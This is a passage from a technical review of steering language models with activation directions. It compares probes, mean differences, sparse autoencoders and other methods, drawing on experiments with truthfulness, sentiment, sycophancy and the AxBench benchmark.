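The experiments used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a Qwen model with 9 billion and a Gemma model with 12 billion, each at a layer a little before the middle. For truthfulness, the researchers probed the models' activations on TruthfulQA questions followed by a true or false answer. They measured the steering effect as the change in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most probable false one. For sentiment, they probed activations on Yelp reviews. They then gave the model the opening of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured how much steering raised the probability of eight positive words relative to eight negative ones.

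In all six combinations of model and attribute, classification worked best near η = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with η between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference.

Gemma's mean difference classified little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but steering with it worked about as well as in the other models. Sadeghi and Becker found that a large part of this vector neither separates the classes nor steers. That part adds noise to a classifier's score, but it mostly just makes steering less efficient.

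The researchers repeated the measurements at ten depths in each model with a smaller set of directions. Directions nearer the mean difference steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and attribute, and in 55 of them the best ranges for steering and classification did not overlap. The one exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of the Llama model, where the mean difference had no useful effect.

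Steering effects also varied by layer in ways that probe performance did not predict. At layer 28 of the Llama model, the best probe still had an AUROC of 0.94 for truthfulness, but steering with the mean difference had almost no effect (0.01, compared with 0.46 at layer 10). Sentiment steering stayed strong up to the late layers. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) also reports that the best layers for probing and steering differ in multimodal models.

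The next table shows the steering effect of two directions as a multiple of the mean difference's effect. The first is the direction at η = τ, which is near the best probe. The second is the best direction in the family, which the researchers chose on one half of the test data and measured on the other. The "matched" columns show a second experiment, in which they computed the directions from texts that were the same as, or closer to, the texts they steered.

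| Attribute | Model | η = τ | η = τ, matched | Best direction | Best direction, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

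For truthfulness in the main experiment, the probe was only 21 to 64 percent as effective as the mean difference, and no other direction was clearly better than the mean difference. A simple calculation largely explains the probe's weakness. If only the part of the push along Δμ matters, the effect of a direction w is

effect of w / effect of Δμ ≈ (strength allowed for w / strength allowed for Δμ) × cos(w, Δμ)

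The cosine at the probe end of the family was between 0.25 and 0.46, or an angle of roughly 63 to 76 degrees. Within the budget, the push could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which was not enough to make up for the angle. This formula predicted the best range for steering in all six cases, though it underestimated the probe in Gemma. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) simplifies its theory by treating the discriminant and the mean difference as strongly correlated under certain conditions, and such large angles limit how far that approach applies.

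Sentiment looked less like a counterexample when the researchers computed the directions from the same prompts they steered. They had first computed the directions from up to 120 words of a review, then steered at the end of a much shorter prompt with a fixed closing phrase. In that setup, the best sentiment probe in each model steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 percent better. With directions computed from the steering prompts, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31 percent in Qwen, and the probe became much weaker relative to the mean difference.

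Researchers often compute a style vector from activations averaged over finished texts, then add it while the model is still writing. The activations they averaged may therefore differ from the ones they steer in more than style. It makes sense to compute the mean difference from activations like those it will be added to before trying a more complicated direction.

Matching the texts did not always favour the mean difference. For truthfulness in Gemma, the probe steered 30 percent better than the mean difference when the texts were matched. Removing an instruction from the steering prompt had cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19, while the probe's fell less, from about 0.36 to 0.25. The best range for steering was still nearer the mean difference than the best range for classification was, but the mean difference was a poor choice in this case.

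The steering method also matters. When Sadeghi and Becker rotated activations toward a direction instead of adding it, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 73 percent for truthfulness in Llama and by 40 percent in Qwen. With intermediate directions, the rotation affected the test questions more than the neutral sentences, so these figures probably overstate the advantage of those directions.

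The steering effects in the table are changes in probability, and a model may still not give the true answer even when steering makes it more probable. In one experiment with generated answers, the same study steered the models toward saying "I don't know" to 4,000 factual questions. Among questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering with the mean difference raised the share it declined to answer by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Steering with the probe raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points. The difference was clear only in Llama, so a probe can sometimes steer about as well as the mean difference.

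### Trained probes

Sadeghi and Becker calculated all their directions from formulas, but most researchers train probes by logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a linear classifier. With unlimited data from two normally distributed classes with the same covariance, logistic regression would find the Fisher discriminant, but with few texts and thousands of dimensions, it can find a different direction.

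*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares trained probes with mean differences in the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It studies deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and whether the model recognises that a lot is at stake in a conversation. Bajwa and Poesio measured steering by asking the model whether a conversation showed the behaviour, scored on the scale Marks and Tegmark used, and by having another model rate newly generated answers.

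The results for deception and high stakes agree with those of Sadeghi and Becker. On real conversations, a trained probe detected high stakes slightly better than the mean difference (AUROC 0.77 against 0.74). At steering strength 2, the mean difference scored 1.34 and the probe 0.32. However, this comparison has the same weakness as the earlier ones, because the researchers scaled the vectors as Marks and Tegmark did, and the mean difference made the generated text less coherent while the probe did not.

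For sycophancy, the ranking was reversed. The mean difference of last-token activations was the best detector, but the best steering vector came from a trained probe that also learned which tokens to weight more. Bajwa and Poesio suspect their data caused this. The sycophantic and honest replies were almost identical except for the last word, so averaging over all tokens diluted the difference. They did not steer with the last-token mean difference, which might have done better.

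The two measures of steering also gave conflicting results. On arithmetic questions, steering with the mean difference at strength 1 made the model less likely to describe a conversation as sycophantic. At the same strength, the judge's sycophancy rating for the model's own answers rose from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10, while coherence fell to 4.2. For deception, steering hardly changed the generated answers. These results make it hard to say which direction steers best, and they show that a change in how a model classifies text is weak evidence of a change in how it writes.

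The closest evidence on style comes from Banayeeanzade and colleagues, who steered emotion in a narrow band of layers and found practically no difference between using probe weights and using mean differences. A probe's direction is therefore worth testing, but the probe's accuracy alone is not a reason to steer with it.

### Carrying directions to another model

A direction from one model does not work directly in another, because each model arranges its activations differently and may use a different number of dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker therefore fitted linear maps between their models on 12,800 neutral texts. If the activations of models A and B are related by

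h_B ≈ M h_A + b

then adding v in model A corresponds to adding Mv in model B, since b cancels when one activation is subtracted from another. A probe needs the reverse map, because it has to translate an activation from B back to A before scoring it:

h_A ≈ N h_B + c

w · h_A ≈ (Nᵀw) · h_B + constant

The probe for model B is therefore Nᵀw. A direction can lose almost all its effect if it is transferred with the wrong rule. Gemma's mean difference had 62 to 81 percent of the effect of the other models' own vectors when the researchers transferred it as a steering vector, and practically none when they transferred it as a probe.

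With the correct rules, probes transferred better than steering vectors. Probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, while the mean difference kept 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of 12 cases (two attributes across six ordered pairs of models). Steering transferred best for sentiment from Llama to Qwen and worst for truthfulness from Llama to Gemma.

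The difference is less clear than it looks from these figures. AUROC changes little near its maximum, so a probe at 0.97 can lose a third of its separation d and still keep about 85 percent of its above-chance score. When the researchers compared d instead, the probe kept 65 to 79 percent of it and did better in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fitted the test texts worse than neutral text, which may explain part of the loss in steering. By the criteria the researchers set in advance, 9 of the 12 cases were inconclusive, and the cases are not independent because they come from only three models.

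### What this means for authors' styles

None of these experiments tested authorship. With only a few hundred texts by one author, a useful discriminant would probably need a larger η, which would bring its direction closer to the mean difference.

Within-class spread might still be useful for style. If an author writes about many subjects, the activations will vary widely along subject directions, and the discriminant will give those directions less weight. An intermediate direction could then leak less content than the mean difference. This would not help for an author who writes only about sailing, because the subject hardly varies within the class and the discriminant would weight it heavily. The results so far concern probes fitted to labels, not to the effects of interventions, and do not show which point in the family would be best for an author.

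## Why a direction works in some contexts and fails in others

Most of the steering results so far are averages over many texts. The same steering vector can have a strong effect on one text, none on another and the opposite effect on a third. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) explains these differences by writing the effect of a small push along the vector as a product of three factors. The push works only if the model's output responds to it, if the words that express the concept are plausible in that context, and if the push favours those words over others.

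### How a small push changes the next word

Shafran and Geva measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability q of a set of marker words. For formality, the markers might include "purchase" and "obtain". If zᵢ is the model's score for token i, the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j)

Adding a small vector v to an activation changes each score by some amount uᵢ. To a good approximation, u = Jv, where the matrix J records how strongly each score responds to each number in the activation. The probabilities then change by

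Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

where ū is the average change in score, weighted by probability. A word therefore gains probability only if its score rises by more than the average. Raising every score equally changes nothing.

Adding up these changes over the marker words gives the change in q. To split it into factors, let rᵢ be 1 for marker words and 0 for all other tokens. The change in q is then the covariance between r and u, with each token weighted by its probability. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

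Δq ≈ σ(u) × σ(r) × corr(r, u)

Shafran and Geva call σ(u) the capacity of the push, since it measures how much the push changes the scores relative to one another. They call σ(r) the responsiveness of the context. Because r is 0 or 1, σ(r) equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when the marker words have half of the probability and only 0.1 when they have 1 percent. It is also low when the marker words are almost certain, because their probability can't rise much further. They call the correlation the alignment, which is positive if the push favours the marker words and negative if it favours other words.

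Suppose a sentence can continue with the formal words "purchase" or "obtain", each with a probability of 0.1, or with the less formal "buy" or "get", each with a probability of 0.4. A push raises the scores of the formal words by 0.2 and lowers those of the others by 0.05. The capacity is 0.1, the responsiveness 0.4 and the alignment 1, so the probability of a formal word rises by about 0.04, from 0.20 to 0.24. Another push raises the scores of "purchase" and "buy" by 0.1 and lowers those of "obtain" and "get" by 0.1. It has the same capacity, but its alignment is zero, so the probability of a formal word stays at 0.20.

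If the formal words had a total probability of only 0.002, the responsiveness would fall from 0.4 to about 0.045. The first push would also lose capacity, and its effect would shrink from 0.04 to 0.0005, because improbable words count for little in σ(u). So capacity and responsiveness partly overlap, which may be why Shafran and Geva rarely found contexts with low responsiveness and high capacity.

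### Fifty concepts and their marker words

The experiments used 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. GPT-4.1-mini completed 304 sentence openings such as "The main takeaway is", once for each concept and once neutrally. From 243 of these openings, the researchers computed a mean difference and a linear probe for every concept at five depths in each model.

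The marker words for a concept are all tokens that occur at least once in its training completions and never in the neutral ones. The lists probably contain many words that the neutral completions lack only by chance. The rule also excludes most commas and words such as "the" or "which", because the neutral completions contain them too. Marker words can therefore represent tone and diction much better than sentence structure, since writing long sentences with many subordinate clauses doesn't require distinctive words.

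The derivation also works if r gives each token a weight, for example based on how much more often an author uses it than other writers do. Shafran and Geva extend it to later words by adding the effects at several positions. However, they keep the words in between fixed, so the calculation cannot show whether a push would make the model write a different sentence.

### Capacity

For small pushes, capacity also determines how much the output changes overall. If a researcher adds v with strength λ, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities is approximately

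½ λ² σ(u)²

Sadeghi and Becker held this same quantity fixed as the side effect when they compared probes with mean differences. Shafran and Geva checked the formula with 64 random directions at 14 strengths, and it predicted the actual change closely. High capacity means that a push of a given length changes the output a lot, whether or not the change is intended, so it is not an advantage in itself.

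The output responds strongly to only a few directions. To count them, the researchers calculated how sensitive the output is along each of a set of perpendicular directions, then combined these sensitivities λ₁, λ₂, … into an effective number:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This number would be 10 if ten directions were equally sensitive and all others had no effect. The median was between 23 and 47 in the four models, or about 1 percent of the activation's dimensions. It was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13, and rose to 37 to 97 in late ones. The sensitive directions also differ from one context to another.

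Mean differences had 26.4 percent more capacity than linear probes and 90.4 percent more than random directions of the same length. Even so, by a rough estimate, most of a typical mean difference lies along directions to which the output hardly responds. A random direction has about 1 percent of its squared length in a sensitive subspace with 1 percent of the dimensions. Sensitivity grows with the square of capacity, so a mean difference, with 1.9 times the capacity, has perhaps 4 percent of its squared length there.

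### Responsiveness

Steering mostly shifts probability among tokens that were already plausible. Shafran and Geva increased the steering strength and recorded which tokens gained probability. At strengths that kept the text fairly fluent (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), about 94.5 percent of the gains went to the 2.5 percent of tokens that were most probable without steering. Random directions gave a similar result, so the context seems to limit which tokens gain probability more than the steering vector does.

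The figure of 94.5 percent is not surprising, because 2.5 percent of a modern model's vocabulary is several thousand tokens, enough to include nearly every sensible continuation. The results under stronger steering are more informative. In Llama and Mistral, tokens outside that 2.5 percent gained substantial probability only at strengths that reduced fluency below 0.6. In Gemma and Qwen, they gained little even at those strengths.

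This helps explain why steering in *Beyond Multiple Choice* needed less strength when the prompt also asked for the desired sentiment. The instruction presumably made positive words more probable, so a weaker push from the vector was enough. Something similar may happen as the model writes. After a modern question, "thou" has almost no probability, but once the model has written one archaic phrase, others become more likely, and the same steering vector can have a larger effect.

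### Alignment

Shafran and Geva also calculated which direction would most efficiently raise the probability of the marker words in each context. For the same concept, the directions from different contexts were nearly perpendicular in early layers, and in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 even in late layers. The best direction from one context, when used in another, kept less than 10 percent of the alignment of that context's own best direction in early layers and at most 40 percent in late layers.

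These figures may exaggerate the problem for ordinary steering. The formula for the best direction resembles the Fisher discriminant with a very small η, so the result can depend on minor details of a single context. Two such directions can be almost perpendicular while a mean difference, which averages over hundreds of texts, is moderately well aligned with both. Still, no fixed vector can be close to the best direction in every context. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) also attributes the varying effects of steering to geometry that differs between inputs, though it still assumes that concepts are linear directions.

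One of Shafran and Geva's examples shows how alignment can matter more than capacity. A model reads "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and must predict the next word. Shafran and Geva added a mean difference for "green" at each token in turn and calculated how much this would raise the probability of "green" as the answer. Responsiveness is the same at every token because the answer always comes at the end.

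The last token has the highest capacity, but the alignment there is only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green" seven tokens earlier. Adding the vector at "green" therefore has 3.2 times the effect. Since the alignment is 6.3 times as high at "green", these numbers imply that the last token has about twice the capacity. The same push toward "green" apparently means different things at the two positions.

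### When one factor is low

To test how much each factor matters in practice, Shafran and Geva ran 16,000 passages of web text and applied steering to each at the last token or one of the seven tokens before it. They grouped the cases by whether each factor was in its highest or lowest quarter, and measured how much the probability of the marker words changed.

The effect of steering was 84 percent smaller when capacity was low, and 95 percent smaller when responsiveness was low, than when all three factors were high. When alignment was low, steering made the marker words less probable on average. When all three factors were low, steering had practically no effect.

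Some of this follows from arithmetic, because a product is small whenever one of its factors is small. The experiment also shows that the approximation holds for pushes of realistic size and that unfavourable contexts are common, with exactly one factor low in 26 to 31 percent of the sorted cases. The reversal is the most important result for anyone who steers with a fixed vector, because pushing harder in a context where the effect reverses would make matters worse.

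*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar reversal in a small Gemma model that answers questions about social bias and safety. A vector computed to favour correct answers did so when the model already leaned toward the correct answer, but when the model leaned toward an incorrect answer, the vector pushed it further toward that answer.

Researchers can also use the three factors to decide where to steer. Before the model wrote each new word, Shafran and Geva calculated the predicted effect of steering at every position in the text, then steered only the best quarter of positions. This worked better than steering a random quarter in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44 percent on average. Steering the worst quarter gave results 15.5 percent worse than steering a random quarter. The comparison does not include steering at every position, the usual practice,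 and the method requires extra calculations for every word the model writes.

### Causal probes

Shafran and Geva then used capacity to improve linear probes. For each concept and layer, they averaged the sensitivity of the output over many contexts and kept the 128 most sensitive directions, about 3 to 4 percent of all dimensions. They trained a linear probe and, after each training step, removed the part of its weights outside the subspace spanned by these directions. They call the result a causal probe.

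To test it, they had the models continue 16 neutral sentence openings and scored each text by the harmonic mean of another model's ratings for concept and fluency. Causal probes improved on ordinary probes in all four models:

| Model | Median improvement in steering score |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 118% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 57% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 23% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 17% |

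The probes' accuracy at detecting a concept fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. Most of the gain in steering came from clearer expression of the concept, and fluency improved only slightly.

Causal probes often did no better than the plain mean difference, which takes far less computation. They may be most useful when a researcher wants one direction for both detection and steering. Shafran and Geva did not compare them with a mean difference restricted to the same subspace. That comparison would be the natural next step if most of the mean difference's length has little effect on the output.

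It is also unclear why the restriction helps. Removing a part of the vector that the output does not respond to leaves Jv unchanged, so for small pushes the shorter vector has the same effect. The researchers chose the best strength for each direction separately, so an ordinary probe should have been able to make up for low capacity with a stronger push. The benefit may therefore arise mainly at larger strengths, where the linear approximation no longer holds and the part that the restriction removes would start to disrupt the text. Alternatively, training within the subspace may improve the probe's alignment.

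### How often steering goes the wrong way

The three factors explain why a vector can fail on a particular input, but not how often it does. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* used multiple-choice questions to measure this for 36 behaviours of a Llama 2 chat model, none of which is a writing style. For example, one set of questions tests whether the model prefers 10 dollars now to 100 dollars in a week.

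For each behaviour, the study took 250 questions and recorded the model's activations at layer 13 after an answer that shows the behaviour and after one that does not. The steering vector was the average difference between the two. The study then measured, on 500 other questions, whether steering raised the score of the answer that shows the behaviour relative to the alternative. Because this measure compares scores instead of probabilities, responsiveness does not affect it. If steering lowers the relative score, the vector favours the alternative on that question, which corresponds to poor alignment.

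Steering toward the behaviour increased it on average, but decreased it on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3 to 50 percent depending on the behaviour, and 50 percent is what one would expect from a vector with no consistent effect. Some of the decreases may be very small, since any decrease counts. Part of the problem could come from the question format, because models tend to favour certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", whatever the question.

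### Predicting reliability from the training examples

One of two properties of the training examples that predicted reliable steering was how closely their activation differences agreed in direction. For each pair of answers i, let dᵢ be the difference between the two activations, and let v be the average of all dᵢ. Agreement is the average cosine between dᵢ and v. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

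Disagreement also makes the steering vector shorter, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. The differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), which is nearly as long as either. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) are just as long, but their average is only (1, 0). A typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest.

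These ratios correspond to angles between v and the individual differences. If all differences have the same length, the average cosine is the length of v divided by that length. A ratio of 2 then means a cosine of 0.5, or an angle of about 60 degrees, and a ratio of 4 means 0.25, or about 76 degrees. So even for the most reliable behaviours, the steering vector only loosely approximates what distinguishes the two answers to any one question.

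Low agreement can be harmless if it comes from random variation specific to each question, because averaging removes most of that variation and the vector may still steer well. It is a more serious problem if the behaviour itself corresponds to different directions in different questions. The average cosine does not distinguish between these two cases.

The other predictor is how well the two classes separate along the steering vector, measured as the distance between their means in standard deviations. Greater separation went with larger and more reliable steering effects. This does not necessarily contradict Sadeghi and Becker's finding that Gemma's mean difference steered well although it classified poorly, because they compared different directions for the same attribute, while this study compared different attributes using the same kind of direction.

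The study also reports that trained classifiers separated the two classes completely or almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. That result has little value, because the study tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations it used to train them, and a linear classifier can memorise that many activations when each has 4,096 dimensions.

To improve the training examples, the study tried seven kinds of prompts, some with an explicit instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. Instructions made the differences agree much better, but the resulting vectors were no more reliable. Depending on the kind of prompt, steering still moved answers the wrong way on 29 to 43 percent of questions. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing attributes whose examples were collected in the same way, but raising it by changing the prompts does not guarantee better steering.

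The vectors from different prompts often pointed in different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. They tended to work well for the same behaviours, but not always on the same questions. A vector's reliability seems to depend mainly on the behaviour, but the questions it fails on also depend on how the researcher computed it.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require a steering vector. It applies the model's output layer directly to an activation from an earlier layer and checks whether the most probable token is the correct answer. Across 24 simple two-way distinctions and five models, the best accuracy at any layer had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. This makes sense because a vector that the output layer already translates into the right words should be well aligned.

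The test is less promising for style. It works only for single-token answers, and the correlation among tasks with different formats was just 0.18. Its prediction that steering would fail in the middle layers of a small Gemma model was correct for facts, but emotion vectors have worked well in other models' middle layers.

Agreement and separation are easier to apply to writing style. A researcher with formal and informal versions of the same texts can calculate both before generating anything. For most behaviours in the reliability study, 150 pairs were enough to produce a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the vector from 500 pairs. For a real author without matched texts, agreement depends on how the researcher pairs the texts, so only separation is well defined. Content leakage can also raise either measure.

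Some attributes may have no available direction that works. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction, including probe weights and the mean difference, to make a small model answer correctly more often. None consistently changed the model's success, although the tests were small.

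## Class averages against other ways of finding directions

Probes and mean differences are two of many ways to find a direction. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of steering a model, including prompting and fine-tuning, on 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma models. The mean difference was one of the best methods for detecting a concept, but it steered the models far less well than prompting did. The benchmark dates from January 2025 and its models from 2024, but researchers still use it to test new steering methods.

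### 500 concepts and a judge

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. Typical concepts are biographical information, C++ syntax and references to rental services. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini answered 72 instructions and included the concept in every answer. For the contrast set, Gemma wrote 72 answers to other instructions, with no concept to include. The data for one concept cost less than a cent.

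GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the contrast set, so every mean difference also includes the difference between the two models' writing styles. Sarfati and colleagues found that linear probes can distinguish even two closely related GPT models. The contrast set also mixes prose, code and mathematics, while the positive examples for any one concept are all in one genre. A direction for a programming concept therefore partly separates code from prose.

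In the detection task, each method has to tell texts that contain a concept from texts that do not. To make this harder, GPT-4o-mini wrote some of the negative test texts around a different meaning of a related word. For a concept about bridges over rivers, such a text might mention the card game bridge. Each method scores every token, the researchers combine the token scores into one score per text, and AUROC measures how well these scores separate the two groups of texts.

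In the steering task, Gemma answers ten everyday instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. GPT-4o-mini then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether it contains the concept, whether it relates to the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. An ordinary average would give 1.33 to a fluent, relevant answer that ignores the concept, which would reward a method that does nothing. The researchers used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and the other five to calculate the final score.

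One of the concepts, positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences, is close to a style. Wu and colleagues asked Gemma to explain natural selection while they steered it with an autoencoder feature, and it described the process as "a resounding success" with enthusiastic attendees. The judge gave this answer 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, for a harmonic mean of 1.2. When a prompt asked for positivity instead, the model explained evolution properly and compared it to an artist at work, and the answer scored 1.5.

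### The competing methods

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who developed the steering software EasySteer, distinguish between methods that analyse recorded activations and methods that train a vector on the model's output. Adding the vector takes the same amount of computation whichever method produced it. In their tests, steering all 28 layers of a small model slowed it by about 12 percent on short texts and 6 percent on long ones.

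The mean difference and the linear probe are both computed from activations. AxBench averages over every token of every text to get the mean difference, and trains the probe to classify single tokens, each given the label of its text. It scales both directions to length one.

Two further methods use principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The simpler one takes the first principal component of the positive examples. This direction describes how texts that contain the concept differ from one another, which may have nothing to do with the concept. The other method, called linear artificial tomography, pairs up activations at random from both classes, scales each difference to length one and takes the first principal component of the differences:

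δ = (hᵢ − hⱼ) / ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

Without the scaling, and with equally large classes, this would be the direction of greatest variance in the matrix

Σ + ¼ Δμ Δμᵀ

The method therefore finds the mean difference only if the concept causes more variation than anything else in the texts. In the earlier example of formal and informal texts with variances of 4 and 0.25, the component lies about 20 degrees from the mean difference, because it mostly follows the dimension with the larger variance.

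A sparse autoencoder finds directions without any labels. It is a small network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from that list:

a = σ(W h + c)

h ≈ b + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

The function σ sets small or negative values to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few non-zero values. Each position j in the list is a feature, aⱼ measures how active it is, and wⱼ is its direction. The researchers detected a concept by using the activity of the feature whose description matched it, and steered by adding that feature's direction. In a variant, they ignored the descriptions and picked the feature that best separated the labelled training examples.

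A trained steering vector comes from the kind of search that Subramani and colleagues ran for single sentences, except that one vector v has to make all 72 positive answers as probable as possible:

maximise the sum of log P(next token | earlier tokens, with h + v in place of h)

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains one direction w for both tasks. The detection score of a token is h · w, or zero if that is negative. During training, the method adds w to every token of a text, multiplied by the average of the text's k highest detection scores:

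h′ = h + (average of the k highest scores) × w

Training makes the example answers more probable under this change and pushes the scores of all other tokens toward zero, so the direction has to both respond to the concept and change the output.

Fine-tuning changes the model or adds trained components to it. The benchmark includes full fine-tuning, which adjusts all weights; LoRA, which trains a small correction to some of them; and LoReFT, which trains small changes to the activations at several layers. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt instructing Gemma to bring up the concept, optionally with examples. In the detection task, prompting means asking GPT-4o-mini whether a text contains the concept.

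### How the ranking changes

These are the detection scores (AUROC):

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
| Prompting | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 |
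| Word counts | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| Trained vector | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.854 |
| Component of differences | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by description | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 |
| Component of positive examples | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 |

And these are the steering scores, on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
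|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by description | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
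| Component of differences | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Component of positive examples | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| Trained vector | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The probe detects concepts as well as the mean difference but steers less than half as well, and even the two principal components steer better than the probe. Sadeghi and Becker's later findings on truthfulness agree with this. Similarly, using labels to choose the autoencoder feature raised the average detection score from 0.70 to 0.92 but slightly lowered the steering score.

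The mean difference has low steering scores in absolute terms. The description of the ratings suggests that each answer gets its own harmonic mean, in which case any answer without a zero rating scores at least 1. If so, an average of 0.24 means that at most a quarter of the answers were on topic, were fluent and contained the concept.

The trained vector's failure is suspicious because it was trained for steering. Shafran and colleagues later found that a trained vector steered better than centroids, mean differences or autoencoder features. AxBench tuned its vector's training settings for detection, not steering. It also set every method's steering strength as a multiple of that method's highest detection score, although training had already given this vector a suitable length. The failure probably reflects these choices more than a weakness of trained vectors.

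In AxBench, counting words detects concepts almost as well as the best methods, without using a language model. A high detection score there is therefore not evidence that a direction captures anything beyond vocabulary.

The mean difference detected concepts about equally well at both layers, but it steered about twice as well at the earlier layer of each model. Model size mattered most for prompting, which improved greatly from the smaller Gemma to the larger one, while the mean difference's performance hardly changed. In Braun and colleagues' experiments on steering summaries, prompting caught up with steering in larger models.

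ReFT-r1 comes much closer to fine-tuning than any other single-direction method. Its directions also transfer between models. Wu and colleagues trained directions for about 16,000 concepts in both Gemma models and fitted a map from one set to the other. On held-out concepts, directions mapped from the smaller model to the larger one detected concepts as well as the larger model's own directions (0.974 against 0.966) and kept 86 percent of the steering score. They also trained a model to produce a direction from a written description of a concept. Its directions did equally well at detection but kept only 74 percent of the steering score.

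Most concepts in AxBench are subjects or types of word, and the judge checks whether a text contains them. A subject such as rental services may come up in only one sentence of an answer, so averaging over all tokens dilutes it. Formality shows in most sentences, so the mean difference may do better on style than it does in AxBench. Prompting has an advantage in AxBench because every concept started as a written description. It can lose that advantage with an author's style, which may not have an adequate description, although a prompt can include samples of the author's writing instead.

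### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Researchers who favour sparse autoencoders value them because one training run yields tens of thousands of directions, including some for concepts that nobody thought to look for, which labelled methods cannot find. A researcher can inspect each direction by reading the texts that activate it, whereas a mean difference is a single vector that gives no indication of what it contains. For style, this could let researchers identify the habits that distinguish an author instead of only imitating the author's style as a whole. Wu and colleagues reply that labelled directions take so few resources to produce that researchers can make them in similar numbers, and add new ones without retraining anything.

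AxBench may also have underrated the autoencoders. The feature descriptions, which older language models wrote automatically, often name a single word when the feature covers something broader. A wrong description lowers the autoencoder's score, while the labelled methods learn from examples that match the description. For the smaller Gemma, the autoencoder was also made for a different version of the model, one without instruction training.

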